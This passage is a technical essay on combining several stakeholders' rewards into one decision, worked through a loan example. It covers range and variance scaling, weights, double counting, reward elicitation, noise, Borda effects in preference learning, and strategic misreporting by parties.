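When two parties rank three actions in opposite orders, each extreme is one party's worst action, with a scaled reward of 0 for that party. The middle action therefore wins even if its scaled rewards are only 0.01 each. The full loan would still lose if rewards were kept slightly away from zero, as Vineis and colleagues do in their analysis of robustness. If every 0 became 0.01, its score would be 0.01.

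The sum still grants the loan to this applicant under all three methods. It is less stable for a more flexible applicant, who gives the lower amount 0.80 instead of 0.60:

| Scaling | Product, original applicant | Sum, original applicant | Sum, flexible applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grant, 0.195 to 0.162 | Grant, 1.95 to 1.65 | Grant, 1.95 to 1.85 |
| Zero to best | Grant, 0.500 to 0.415 | Grant, 2.50 to 2.27 | Grant, 2.50 to 2.47 |
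| Range | Lower, 0.222 to 0 | Grant, 2.00 to 1.86 | Lower, 2.08 to 2.00 |
| Variance | Needs a zero | Grant, 0.88 to 0.55 | Lower, 0.89 to 0.65 |

The variance scores are in standard deviations from each party's mean. They have no natural zero, so multiplying them makes no sense.

Range scaling works like a set of weights. It divides each party's rewards by the gap between that party's best and worst actions, which is 0.30 for the bank, 0.90 for the original applicant and 0.25 for the regulator. Adding up the scaled rewards is the same as adding up the original rewards with weights of about 39% for the bank, 13% for the applicant and 47% for the regulator. The applicant therefore gets the smallest weight, despite having the most at stake if the original rewards are comparable across parties.

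### The case for equal ranges

Economists call the sum of range-scaled rewards relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only rule satisfying a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the group's ranking can respond to how strongly people feel. They argue that this change is unavoidable, because we can tell how strongly a party prefers one action to another only by comparing them with other options, such as refusal.

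*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a shorter argument, which measures strength of preference by probabilities. The original applicant regards the lower amount as exactly as good as a 56% chance of the full loan and a 44% chance of refusal. Getting the lower amount instead of the full loan is therefore as bad for this applicant as a drop of 44 percentage points in the chance of the full loan. For the bank, which wants to refuse, the same change is as good as a rise of 50 points in the chance of refusal.

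Their impartiality axiom covers conflicts between two parties in which everyone else is indifferent. If one party's gain equals the other's loss on this measure, the decision-maker must be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, the decision-maker's value is a weighted sum of the parties' values, so if one party gains 0.2 and the other loses 0.2, the changes cancel only if the two parties' weights are equal. Given sufficiently varied preferences, every pair of parties has such a conflict, so all the weights must be equal.

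Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their scale rests on a moral assumption, since it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who regarded equal capacity as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. This is a reasonable defence of range scaling, but anyone who uses it can no longer claim that scaling loses nothing.

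The principle is also easier to accept for people than for a bank, which has no capacity for well-being. A defender could reply that the bank's rewards stand for those of its owners and depositors. But then it seems to matter how many of them there are and how much one small loan affects them, and range scaling ignores both.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, also gives a more practical argument, that normalisation stops one party from overshadowing the rest by reporting enormous utilities. Aziz adds a technical reason, admitting that it is somewhat self-serving, which is that without limits on the utilities, theorists have little hope of proving that a rule comes close to the highest total.

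### The case for equal variance

Sen objected that range scaling isn't the only even-handed method. One could instead set each party's worst action to 0 and make its rewards add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) think some even-handed methods are better than others, and tentatively favour variance scaling. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same with parties in place of theories. Their standard is "equal say", meaning parties with equal standing should have equal influence over decisions.

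Range scaling uses only the scores of each party's best and worst options, so it can give a lot of influence to a party that sorts everything into two groups. Suppose the bank could make six different offers. The regulator cares only about whether an offer breaks a rule, and gives three of them 1 and three of them 0. The applicant gives one offer 1, one 0 and the other four 0.5. Both parties' scores have the same range, but if we pick two offers at random, the regulator's scores for them differ by 0.60 on average and the applicant's by only 0.33. Variance scaling partly corrects this by making the applicant's differences count about 1.7 times as much.

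In a more dramatic example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is always wrong. Under range scaling, one lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. So Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

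There is also a geometric argument for giving each party's rewards equal variance. A party's rewards for three actions are the coordinates of a point in space. Parties who don't care which action is chosen lie on the line where all three coordinates are equal, and they have no influence on which action has the highest total reward. A natural measure of a party's say is therefore its distance from that line. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the party's rewards, so equal say means equal variance.

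However, measuring distance by the largest deviation in any coordinate leads back to range scaling, and measuring it by the sum of the deviations leads to another method, so the geometric argument narrows the choice without settling it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues rely on it together with a second argument for variance scaling, based on how much a party expects to gain from a tiny increase in its weight.

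Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, was impressed by range scaling, despite calling it the dumbest of the methods. One reason is that copying an option doesn't change any party's best or worst score, though it does change the variance. Suppose a loan applicant gives the lower amount a score of 0.71. With three actions (the full loan, the lower amount and refusal), summing the variance-scaled scores selects the full loan. If the bank lists refusal twice, once by letter and once by email, the same method selects the lower amount.

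Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have an answer to this, because their method requires a weight for each option, and two kinds of refusal could share the weight of one. But somebody has to notice that the two are copies. Range scaling doesn't require this, which seems a serious practical advantage for software that generates its own list of options.

### Which actions should set the scale?

A designer can scale each party's rewards over the actions available for one application or over many decisions at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the first method narrow and the second broad. Narrow scaling treats every decision as equally important to every party. If the only actions are granting and refusing, each party gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. The van buyer's cycle then returns when the officer compares the actions two at a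 time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can produce cycles.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) repeats an example of Pearce's in which a narrow scale hides large differences in what people stand to lose. Either four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies a long and terrifying death, or the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the scale includes only these two outcomes, each child's preference counts equally, and the extra toy wins by four votes to one.

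Each child's scale could also include the possibility of being the one who dies. If an extra toy is then worth 0.001, the other four children together lose 0.004 when the fifth recovers, and the fifth gains about 1.

Peitler and Schlag show that if preferences about unavailable options can't affect the ranking, but the list of available options can, a set of otherwise standard axioms leads to range scaling over the available options. If instead preferences about unavailable options can affect the ranking and the list can't, the axioms lead to range scaling over all possible options. So the theorems don't settle which set of options to scale over.

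The toys are a strong argument for the broad method, but its results depend on what counts as possible. Peitler and Schlag discuss a related rule in which the planner supplies the set of relevant outcomes. They warn that the planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking that set. A lender with a vague definition of "all possible loans" could do much the same. The lender can reduce this problem by using a large set of past applications to fix the endpoints before looking at new ones.

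An option nobody wants can also distort a scale. Suppose the bank adds the option of refusing the flexible applicant after a costly investigation, with rewards of 0 for the bank, 0.10 for the applicant and 0.40 for the regulator. Plain refusal is better for the bank and the same for the others. But the added option doubles the bank's range of rewards, so on the new scale the bank gains only 0.25, rather than 0.50, by lending the lower amount instead of the full loan. The full loan now has the higher sum, 2.50 to 2.33, and is chosen.

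Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called a rule that behaves like this "extremely unsatisfactory". They propose setting each party's range over only the Pareto-efficient options, including lotteries. This removes the costly investigation from the calculation and restores the lower amount.

### Weights and their switching points

Explicit weights are at least easy to see. Let the bank's weight be *w* and let the applicant and the regulator share the rest equally. The weighted sums are:

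- Grant: 0.30*w* + 0.825(1 − *w*)
- Lower amount: 0.45*w* + 0.60(1 − *w*)
- Refuse: 0.60*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

The second number in each line is the average of the applicant's and the regulator's rewards. Setting the first two sums equal gives a bank weight of *w* = 0.6, and setting the last two equal gives *w* = 0.7. The loan officer therefore grants the full loan if the bank's weight is below 0.6, lends the lower amount if it is between 0.6 and 0.7, and refuses the loan if it is above 0.7.

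These switching points depend on the scale and the rule. A weighted product raises each reward to the power of its weight before multiplying, so a weight of 0.5 means taking the reward's square root.

| Rule and scale | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original rewards | Below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
| Sum, range-scaled rewards | Below 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.58 | Above 0.58 |
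| Product, original rewards | Below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.79 | Above 0.79 |

A bank that negotiates for half the weight in a sum can't tell what that will get it unless it also knows the scale of the rewards. Half the weight still leads to the full loan with the original rewards, but it leads to the lower amount after range scaling. Anyone who publishes weights should therefore publish the scale too.

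Weights that only represent how much each party counts have no comparable effect on maximin. A designer can multiply each party's reward by a number before finding the lowest reward, but a larger number makes a party look better off, so maximin protects it less.

### Counting a party twice

Suppose the bank's lending and credit-risk departments each submit the bank's rewards, and the software counts them as two parties. The product rule switches to the lower amount (0.073 to 0.059) because it now multiplies by the bank's reward twice. The sum rule still selects the full loan (2.25 to 2.10), and maximin still selects the lower amount, because repeating a reward doesn't change which one is lowest.

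For the sum and the product, listing the bank twice has the same effect as giving it half the weight and the others a quarter each. Under the sum, listing the bank three times makes the full loan and the lower amount tie. Listing it four times makes the lower amount win, and listing it five times makes refusal win.

Copying every party the same number of times does not favour any side. Gonczarowski and Segev adopt a version of this as an axiom, requiring that relative comparisons between options stay the same when several copies of the whole population replace the original. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one party. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes recommendation systems in which language models represent different stakeholders. A designer can split one stakeholder among several agents, which may represent its concerns better but also gives it more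 votes under many voting rules.

Merging parties can be just as unfair. Forster and colleagues note that music copyright policies often treat lyricists, composers and publishers as one group, though their needs differ. One remedy for both problems is to give each stakeholder a fixed total weight and divide that weight among the stakeholder's representatives. If the bank's two departments share one vote, the product again selects the full loan.

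Forster and colleagues also propose measuring each stakeholder's influence on the final ranking. A simple way to do this for the loan is to leave out one party at a time. When the rewards are summed, leaving out the applicant changes the decision to the lower amount, but leaving out the bank or the regulator doesn't change it.

### Overlapping interests

The regulator ranks the three actions exactly as the applicant does, so the applicant's side appears twice in the matrix. With range-scaled rewards, this changes the decision. If only the bank and the applicant are included, the lower amount beats the full loan by 1.06 to 1.00. When the regulator is added, the full loan wins by 2.00 to 1.86.

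Double counting occurs when the regulator's reward is high because the applicant's is. But the regulator might want more lending because it helps local businesses, whose interests appear nowhere else in the matrix. In that case, the regulator and the applicant agree for separate reasons, and counting both isn't double counting. A useful test is to ask whether the regulator's rewards would change if the applicant stopped wanting the loan and everything else stayed the same.

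Suppose half the regulator's score is the applicant's reward and the other half measures financial stability. The stability scores must then be 0.30 for the full loan, 0.60 for the lower amount and 0.70 for refusal, since averaging these with the applicant's rewards gives the regulator's row. The stability half therefore favours refusal. If the regulator reports only that half, the lower amount has the highest sum, by 1.65 to 1.60.

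But this change also doubles the influence of financial stability, which used to make up only half of one party's score. If financial stability keeps its old influence, the full loan wins by 1.45 to 1.35. Anyone who removes a double count therefore has to decide again how much the remaining interest should count.

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) avoid double-counting in a framework for lending and similar decisions. They calculate the social planner's utility entirely from the utilities of the people affected, for example by taking that of the worst-off group, and then weigh only the planner's utility against the lender's. Applicants already count through the planner's utility, so a separate score for them would count them again.

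### Parties left out

Leaving a party out gives it a weight of zero. Vineis and colleagues define a stakeholder broadly, as any "real or symbolic entity" that the system's decisions influence, but their lending experiment includes only three. Their definition would also allow depositors, the applicant's family and other people who want to borrow from the same bank.

Suppose the applicant's mother has guaranteed the loan and will have to pay if her child doesn't. Her rewards might be 0.10 for the full loan, 0.50 for the lower amount and 0.90 for refusal. Including her changes the option with the highest total to the lower amount, which scores 2.15, compared with 2.05 for the full loan and 2.00 for refusal.

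It isn't practical to include everyone a loan affects, and some interests are better represented by an existing party. For example, the regulator could speak for depositors. The designer should then record who speaks for whom, partly because the list may change from case to case. Forster and colleagues let their system skip an agent if recent results have consistently met its objectives. This saves computing time but leaves that stakeholder without a say in the current case.

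Range scaling would divide by zero for a party with no preference among the actions. Peitler and Schlag give such a party a reward of 0 for every action, which doesn't change a sum of rewards. But it would make every action's score zero in a product, so a program that multiplies rewards should leave the party out.

### Adding and removing actions

Suppose the bank adds a loan at a ruinous interest rate, secured on the applicant's home. This loan has a reward of 0.95 for the bank and 0.05 for each of the others. It comes last by the sum, the product, the minimum and the distance to the ideal point, so none of these rules would select it. Yet adding it changes the result of compromise programming, which picks the action closest to the ideal point. The choice moves from the full loan to the lower amount.

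The reason is that the bank's ideal rises from 0.60 to 0.95. Its shortfall grows from 0.30 to 0.65 under the full loan and from 0.15 to 0.50 under the lower amount. The difference between the two is still 0.15, but the rule squares the shortfalls, and squaring makes the same difference count for more when both numbers are larger. The distances are now:

- Full loan: √0.65² = 0.650
- Lower amount: √(0.50² + 0.40² + 0.05²) = 0.642

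Any new action worth more than about 0.92 to the bank has this effect, provided it doesn't raise the other parties' ideals. Scaling over only the Pareto-efficient actions doesn't prevent this, because the ruinous loan is the bank's best action and is therefore efficient.

Adding the ruinous loan, the bank's favourite option, can instead hurt the bank under a different rule. With range-scaled rewards and the flexible applicant, the sum selected the lower amount before the ruinous loan was added. The new loan stretches the bank's range from 0.30 to 0.65, so the bank's preference for the lower amount over the full loan counts for less than half as much. The full loan now wins by 2.00 to 1.94.

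Removing an action can affect the decision just as much. If the bank has a weight of 0.68 in the sum of the original rewards, the lower amount wins with 0.498, against 0.488 for refusal and 0.468 for the full loan. A bank that would rather refuse can make refusal win by leaving the lower amount off the list. This is a good reason not to let one party write the list alone.

To avoid some of these effects, a designer can remove actions that are illegal or that the bank would never offer, then calculate the ideals or ranges and keep the endpoints fixed when the list changes. The list also matters when choosing between rules. Vineis and colleagues range-scale their performance measures over the rules they compare, so adding a very bad rule could change which of the others comes first.

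### When should one party count for more?

Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones. Like equal votes, they are hard to defend when one party has much more at stake. A lender might also argue for extra weight because it is lending its own money. That may justify letting it refuse to lend, but that right is better written as an explicit veto than hidden in a weight of 0.71. A regulator's extra weight would have to be justified by the people it represents, and it should be smaller if those people also appear in the matrix.

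Disadvantage can be another reason. Gupta and colleagues point out that rejection may harm a qualified applicant more if they come from a group with few other opportunities. A designer can include that harm in the applicant's reward or weight, but including it in both would count it twice.

Fairness can also be a reason to limit the influence of a party that really does have more at stake. Philosophers discuss a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that everyone else's hardly matter in a sum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that one could accept that its preferences are that strong and still scale them down out of fairness. They also mention the objection that this idea doesn't extend to moral theories, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Similarly, the loan applicant can complain directly of unfair treatment, while a complaint on behalf of the bank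 has to be about its owners, staff or depositors.

A designer could give any of these reasons to the party that loses influence. Few loan applicants would accept that their concerns count for 13% because they have the largest range, but range scaling has that effect in this case. Designers could find the problem before anyone used the system by converting the scale into the weights it implies, which takes a few lines of code.

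People may not need to agree on exact weights either. When the original rewards are combined in a weighted sum, every bank weight below 0.6 leads to the full loan, so someone who would give the bank a third of the weight and someone who would give it half can approve the same decision. Gupta and colleagues recommend examining the available trade-offs before choosing a standard of fairness. In their example with German credit data, policies that could treat groups differently kept about 98% of the lender's maximum utility while doing nearly as well as possible for the worst-off group. Eliminating inequality between the groups left the lender with less than 75% of that maximum.

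## Where do the rewards come from, and what if they are wrong?

Every rule so far has taken the reward matrix as given. But somebody had to decide that the lower amount is worth 0.60 to the applicant, and another method might have produced 0.50 or 0.80. Vineis and colleagues leave this step outside their framework. They assume that a designer can get reasonably accurate rewards and, except in their analysis of robustness, that the parties report them truthfully. Honest mistakes in the rewards can also cause plenty of trouble.

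### Five sources of rewards

The easiest way to get rewards is to have the designer write a rule, such as "the bank gets 1 for full repayment and 0 for default". Vineis and colleagues did this for their lending experiment. A rule fills every cell of the matrix at once, but it reflects only what the designer believes a bank or an applicant wants. If the designer underestimates how much applicants fear debt, the same mistake affects every applicant, and more data won't reveal it.

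A designer could instead ask each party for ratings, which means nine numbers each if there are three actions and three outcomes. Ratings directly express how strongly someone feels, but people use scales differently, so two applicants who feel the same about an outcome may rate it 0.7 and 0.9. Precise ratings are also hard to give. Few people could say whether a partly repaid smaller loan is worth 0.55 or 0.65 to them.

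Most people find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to specify a reward for each. Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it, which is why developers of language models rely so much on comparisons. But a single comparison doesn't directly measure how much better the preferred option is.

Inferring rewards from past behaviour takes none of the stakeholders' time, and it uses choices that had real consequences. However, those choices depend on people's circumstances as well as what they want. An applicant who accepted a loan at 30% interest may have had no alternative. A bank that refused similar applicants may have disliked the risk or overestimated it, and its records look the same in both cases. If it overestimated the risk, a reward model trained on those records would represent that error as a preference.

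Measured impact, such as profit or missed payments, is easier to check, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened under a different action. For example, nobody observes how a refused applicant would have managed the loan. Vineis and colleagues' second test case uses data from a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve infants' cognitive test scores, so the untreated group provides a comparison. Even then, the scores omit some things that matter to families, and somebody has to convert test points into rewards from 0 to 1.

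### Parties who can't answer

The infants in the home-visit data can't rate anything. The three parties are a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent, whose reward is proportional to the child's test score. So the parent represents the infant, but the designer wrote the rule that sets the parent's reward. A real parent might also dislike having a stranger in the house. That interest is legitimate, but it is the parent's own, and a single score for "the family" would mix it with the child's.

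Future borrowers and people too ill to answer raise the same problem. A designer can at least keep a representative's own interests in a separate row and ask two representatives with different interests to score the same options. A large disagreement suggests that neither score deserves much confidence.

### Asking about outcomes: heart transplants

The United States ranks lung transplant candidates by a weighted score and is considering doing the same for hearts. To help set the weights, officials ask people which of a candidate's attributes, such as blood type or distance from the donor, should count for more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. The researchers instead ask people what the whole system should achieve and leave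 the choice of patients to an optimisation program.

Each question shows two sets of results for the system. In one example, option B gains 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for option A, and has better survival on the waiting list. But B gives transplants to 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6% for A. The respondent chooses A, B or "too close to call". The results are hypothetical and needn't be achievable today, so the answers remain useful if the available policies change.

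The study assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of six measures. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if preferences only had to satisfy the rule that higher values are never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best result for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of measures.

With a weighted sum, every answer rules out some weights, because someone who prefers B to A must have weights that give B the higher total. The program first asks up to 30 questions, each of which cuts through the middle of the remaining possible weights. It then considers millions of candidate weightings, asks the person to compare a small sample, and discards every candidate that the answers rule out as the best match.

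If the weighted-sum assumption holds and every answer is correct, the method guarantees that the estimated weights, expressed as a vector of length 1, are within 0.05 of the true ones. But in simulations where the answers had random errors of up to 0.1, the estimate stayed only within 0.35.

Twenty-six people finished, answering about 40 questions on average. The study excluded another 22 who gave up after about eight. The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so they are an unusual group to represent people waiting for a heart. Each person also answered ten further questions, and the estimated weights predicted 80% of the answers that expressed a preference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better than the weighted sum.

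Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights, trained an allocation policy to maximise the result, and simulated it on data from April to December 2019:

| Measure | Mean weight | Current policy | Life years only | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
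| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible score | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The best possible score comes from allocating hearts with advance knowledge of which donors and patients will arrive. The trained policy comes close to that score, but giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieves about nine-tenths of the same improvement without a survey. The survey mainly improved the transplant rates of the two disadvantaged groups. The score is also calculated from the respondents' average weights, so a high score shows that the policy serves those weights well but doesn't show whether they are the right ones.

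### The normalisation inside an average

Averaging people's weights does not avoid the problem of comparing them, because it is equivalent to the sum rule. A person's reward for a result is the weighted sum of its six measures, so the average of everyone's rewards equals the reward calculated from the average weights.

Comparisons don't reveal how much a person cares overall, because doubling all of someone's weights changes none of their answers. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. They say that averaging requires a common scale and that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1.

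Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six measures. Scaling each person's weight vector to length 1 gives the first person a weight of 1 on life years and the second a weight of 0.41 on each measure. If every measure improves by 0.1, the first person's reward rises by 0.1 and the second's by 0.24, so this scaling gives more influence to people with broad concerns. If each person's weights add up to 1 instead, both rewards rise by 0.1.

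Suppose a policy raises life years by 0.1 and lowers survival on the waiting list by 0.5, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person's weights are scaled to length 1, the average of the two people's weights favors the policy only if the loss is below about 0.34, so the policy fails. If each person's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the limit is 0.70 and the policy passes, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

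The limits of each measure matter too, because the weights alone don't determine the trade-off between measures. In the study, the life-years scale runs from 5 to 22 years and the survival scale from 50% to 100%. With the mean weights in the table (0.37 for life-years and 0.28 for survival), one extra year per donor is worth slightly less than four percentage points of survival.

### How errors pass through a rule

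Suppose every number in the original loan matrix could be wrong by up to the same amount, in whichever direction would do most to change the decision. The full loan's sum is 0.30 higher than that of the lower amount, and six numbers contribute to that gap, so the sum's choice stays the same if each error is below 0.05. Maximin's choice of the lower amount depends mainly on two numbers and holds for errors up to 0.075. The product's choice of the full loan holds only for errors up to about 0.016.

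If random errors in the estimated rewards average zero, the estimated sum is right on average. The estimated minimum still tends to be too low, because a negative error can make a reward look like the lowest when it isn't.

Take an action that gives each of three parties a true reward of 0.50. Each estimate is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.60, independently of the others. The estimated minimum is 0.60 only if all three errors are positive, which has a probability of 1/8. Its average is therefore

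7/8 × 0.40 + 1/8 × 0.60 = 0.425

With ten parties, the average falls to almost exactly 0.40. In general, the lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for the party that is truly worst off. So if that party's estimate is right on average, the lowest estimate can't on average exceed that party's true reward.

This bias can change decisions. Suppose a second action gives one party 0.45 and the other two 0.90, with errors of the same size. Its estimated minimum is right on average, because the other two parties' rewards are too high to affect it. Maximin should choose the equal action, since 0.50 is more than 0.45, but it makes the wrong choice 44% of the time. If the equal action's minimum depended on only one estimate, maximin would choose wrongly 25% of the time. So maximin with noisy rewards tends to penalise actions that treat everyone alike, which its supporters usually want to protect.

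The product of the parties' rewards is known to be sensitive to errors in rewards near zero, which can make the choice between actions no better than a coin toss. Suppose one action gives two parties 0.10 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.30 and 0.25. The products are 0.090 and 0.075, so the first action is the right choice. If the estimate of the 0.10 is equally likely to be 0.05 too low or 0.05 too high, the first product becomes 0.045 or 0.135, and the second action is wrongly chosen half the time.

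A common fix is to raise very small rewards to a minimum value before multiplying them. Vineis and colleagues use a version of this when they calculate how far errors could reduce a rule's overall performance score. They keep every expected reward between μ and 1 − μ, and one part of their bound on the damage is proportional to 1/μ². Reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes that part a hundred times larger, all else equal. They leave several constants in the bound unspecified, so a lender would have to work those out to get a usable figure. A higher minimum makes the 1/μ² part smaller, but it also hides real differences between a party with almost nothing and one with slightly more.

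### What comparisons leave out

More data reduces errors, but if people always choose the option they like better, their comparisons, like rankings, never show how strongly they prefer it.

Real answers are less consistent, and this helps. People are more likely to give conflicting answers when two options seem almost equally good. A standard assumption is that a person with rewards *u* chooses *x* over *y* with probability

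P(x over y) = σ( β (u(x) − u(y)) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A higher β means more consistent answers. At β = 5, someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks the better of two options that differ by 0.2 only 73% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person answered each question many times, the frequencies of their choices would reveal the differences between their rewards.

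Pooling one answer from each of many people doesn't work as well, because σ is nonlinear. Suppose β = 10, half the people gain 1.0 from *x* compared with *y*, and the other half lose 0.1. About 63% of answers then favour *x*. The share would be the same if everybody gained 0.055 from *x*, even though the average gain in the first population is 0.45, about eight times as large.

### Why a pooled fit gives Borda scores

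Developers who train language models on human feedback usually summarise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each option a single score *r* and predicts that *x* beats *y* with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). Software then finds the scores that make the recorded answers most likely.

These fitted scores rank options as a Borda count would, provided that there are enough comparisons and each option can have any score. An option's Borda score is its chance of winning a comparison against a randomly drawn rival. According to Halpern and colleagues, the main step of the proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to language models. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a version in which the Borda score is the sum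 of an option's vote shares against each rival.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an option's score makes the model predict more wins for it, so if the two numbers differed, a small change to the score would improve the fit. All the options face rivals drawn from the same pool, so a higher score means a higher predicted share of wins. The option that actually won more often must therefore have the higher score.

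The loan example shows how this can miss the largest total. For the applicant who gives the lower amount 0.95, that option has the highest total reward, 2.00 against 1.95 for the next best option. If the three parties answer without mistakes and the software pools their answers, the full loan wins two-thirds of its comparisons, the lower amount half and refusal one-third. The fitted scores are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so the model ranks the full loan first.

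These scores predict that the full loan beats the lower amount 62% of the time and refusal 72% of the time, when the real figure is 67% for both. The fit allows these errors because it requires only that the two predictions average 67%.

Less consistent answers would improve the decision. At β = 5, the lower amount wins 60% of its comparisons and the full loan 57%, so the model correctly ranks the lower amount first. At β = 30, the full loan is ahead again, by 61% to 56%. The bank's objection to the full loan is stronger than the other two parties' support for it, but the pooled answers reflect this only if the parties with weak preferences sometimes choose the other way.

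Borda scores favour options that do fairly well against many rivals. This can be a good way to find a compromise, although critics complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner. In the original loan example, the full amount wins. If we add two options, the lower amount paid a day late and two days late, and every party slightly prefers prompt payment, the prompt lower amount gains two points from each party. It now beats the full loan by nine Borda points to eight, even though two of the three parties still prefer the full loan. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but it needs a measure of how similar two options are.

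Siththaranjan and colleagues treat pooled disagreement as an example of "hidden context", something that affects people's answers but isn't available to the model. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. The developer can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree.

### The worst case: distortion

Distortion, the worst-case ratio introduced with the loan votes, can also be written in terms of average reward:

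distortion = worst case over all populations of (highest average reward available) / (average reward under the rule)

A rule that always does as well as possible has a distortion of 1.

When people answer with perfect consistency, the worst case is bad. Gölz and colleagues report that the distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of options, even if the rule can choose at random and the rewards are on a normalised scale. With answers that follow the curve above, it no longer has to grow with the number of options. But if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

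(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with an unlimited number of people. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some population any rule gets at most 40% of the highest possible average. The limit approaches 1 as β approaches 0, since very inconsistent answers carry the most information about strength of preference. The catch is that it then takes a huge number of them to tell the options apart.

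For large β, the distortion of the Borda rule is at least about β, roughly twice the limit. A rule called maximal lotteries comes close to the limit. It chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other choice would be expected to beat it in a vote. Developers usually also require a trained language model to stay close to the original one. Under that requirement, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the method based on maximal lotteries keeps its guarantee.

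These are worst cases. Unlike the developer of a language model, a bank knows which party gave which answer, so it can ask the applicant enough questions to estimate the applicant's row separately. But each party's estimated rewards would still be scaled by how consistently that party answers, because doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling every reward. An applicant who answers erratically would therefore seem to care less than a bank whose software always answers consistently. In the original loan case, if the applicant's β were less than a quarter of the other parties', adding up the estimated rewards would select the lower amount instead of the full loan.

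## What happens when a party misstates its rewards?

An applicant who wants the full loan has a reason to claim falsely that a smaller one would be useless. The experiments by Vineis and colleagues couldn't reveal such lies, because the researchers wrote the parties' reward rules themselves.

### Lies that pay

With honest reports, maximin selects the lower amount, whose lowest reward is the bank's 0.45. Suppose the applicant reports 0.20 for the lower amount instead of 0.60. The lowest reported reward for that amount drops to 0.20, below the full loan's 0.30, so maximin selects the full loan. The applicant's true reward rises from 0.60 to 1.00.

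The sum already selects the full loan, so under that rule the bank is the one with a reason to lie. If it reports rewards of 0, 1 and 1 instead of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, the lower amount wins by 2.20 to 1.65. The bank gains 0.15, and the true total falls by 0.30. If the applicant then reports 1, 0 and 0, the full loan wins again by 1.65 to 1.60.

The two lies happen to cancel out in that exchange. For the applicant who gives the lower amount 0.95, the lower amount has the highest true total. But if this applicant also reports 1, 0 and 0, the full loan wins whatever the bank reports. When everyone exaggerates like this, the reports show only which actions each party supports, and the sum no longer has the advantage of reflecting how strongly each party feels.

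Other rules are open to similar lies:

| Rule | Honest choice | Misreport | New choice | Liar's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lower amount | Applicant gives the lower amount 0.20 | Grant | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (disagreement point zero) | Lower amount | Applicant gives the lower amount 0.20 | Grant | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Sum | Grant | Bank reports 0, 1, 1 | Lower amount | 0.30 to 0.45 |
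| Product | Grant | Bank reports 0, 0, 1 | Refuse | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Straight-line distance to the ideal | Grant | Bank reports 0, 0, 1 | Refuse | 0.30 to 0.60 |

Under the product, a party can veto an action by reporting a reward of 0 for it. The bank could force a refusal the same way under maximin. If the bank and the applicant both report 0 for everything except their favourites, every action scores 0 under either rule, and the decision depends on how the program breaks ties.

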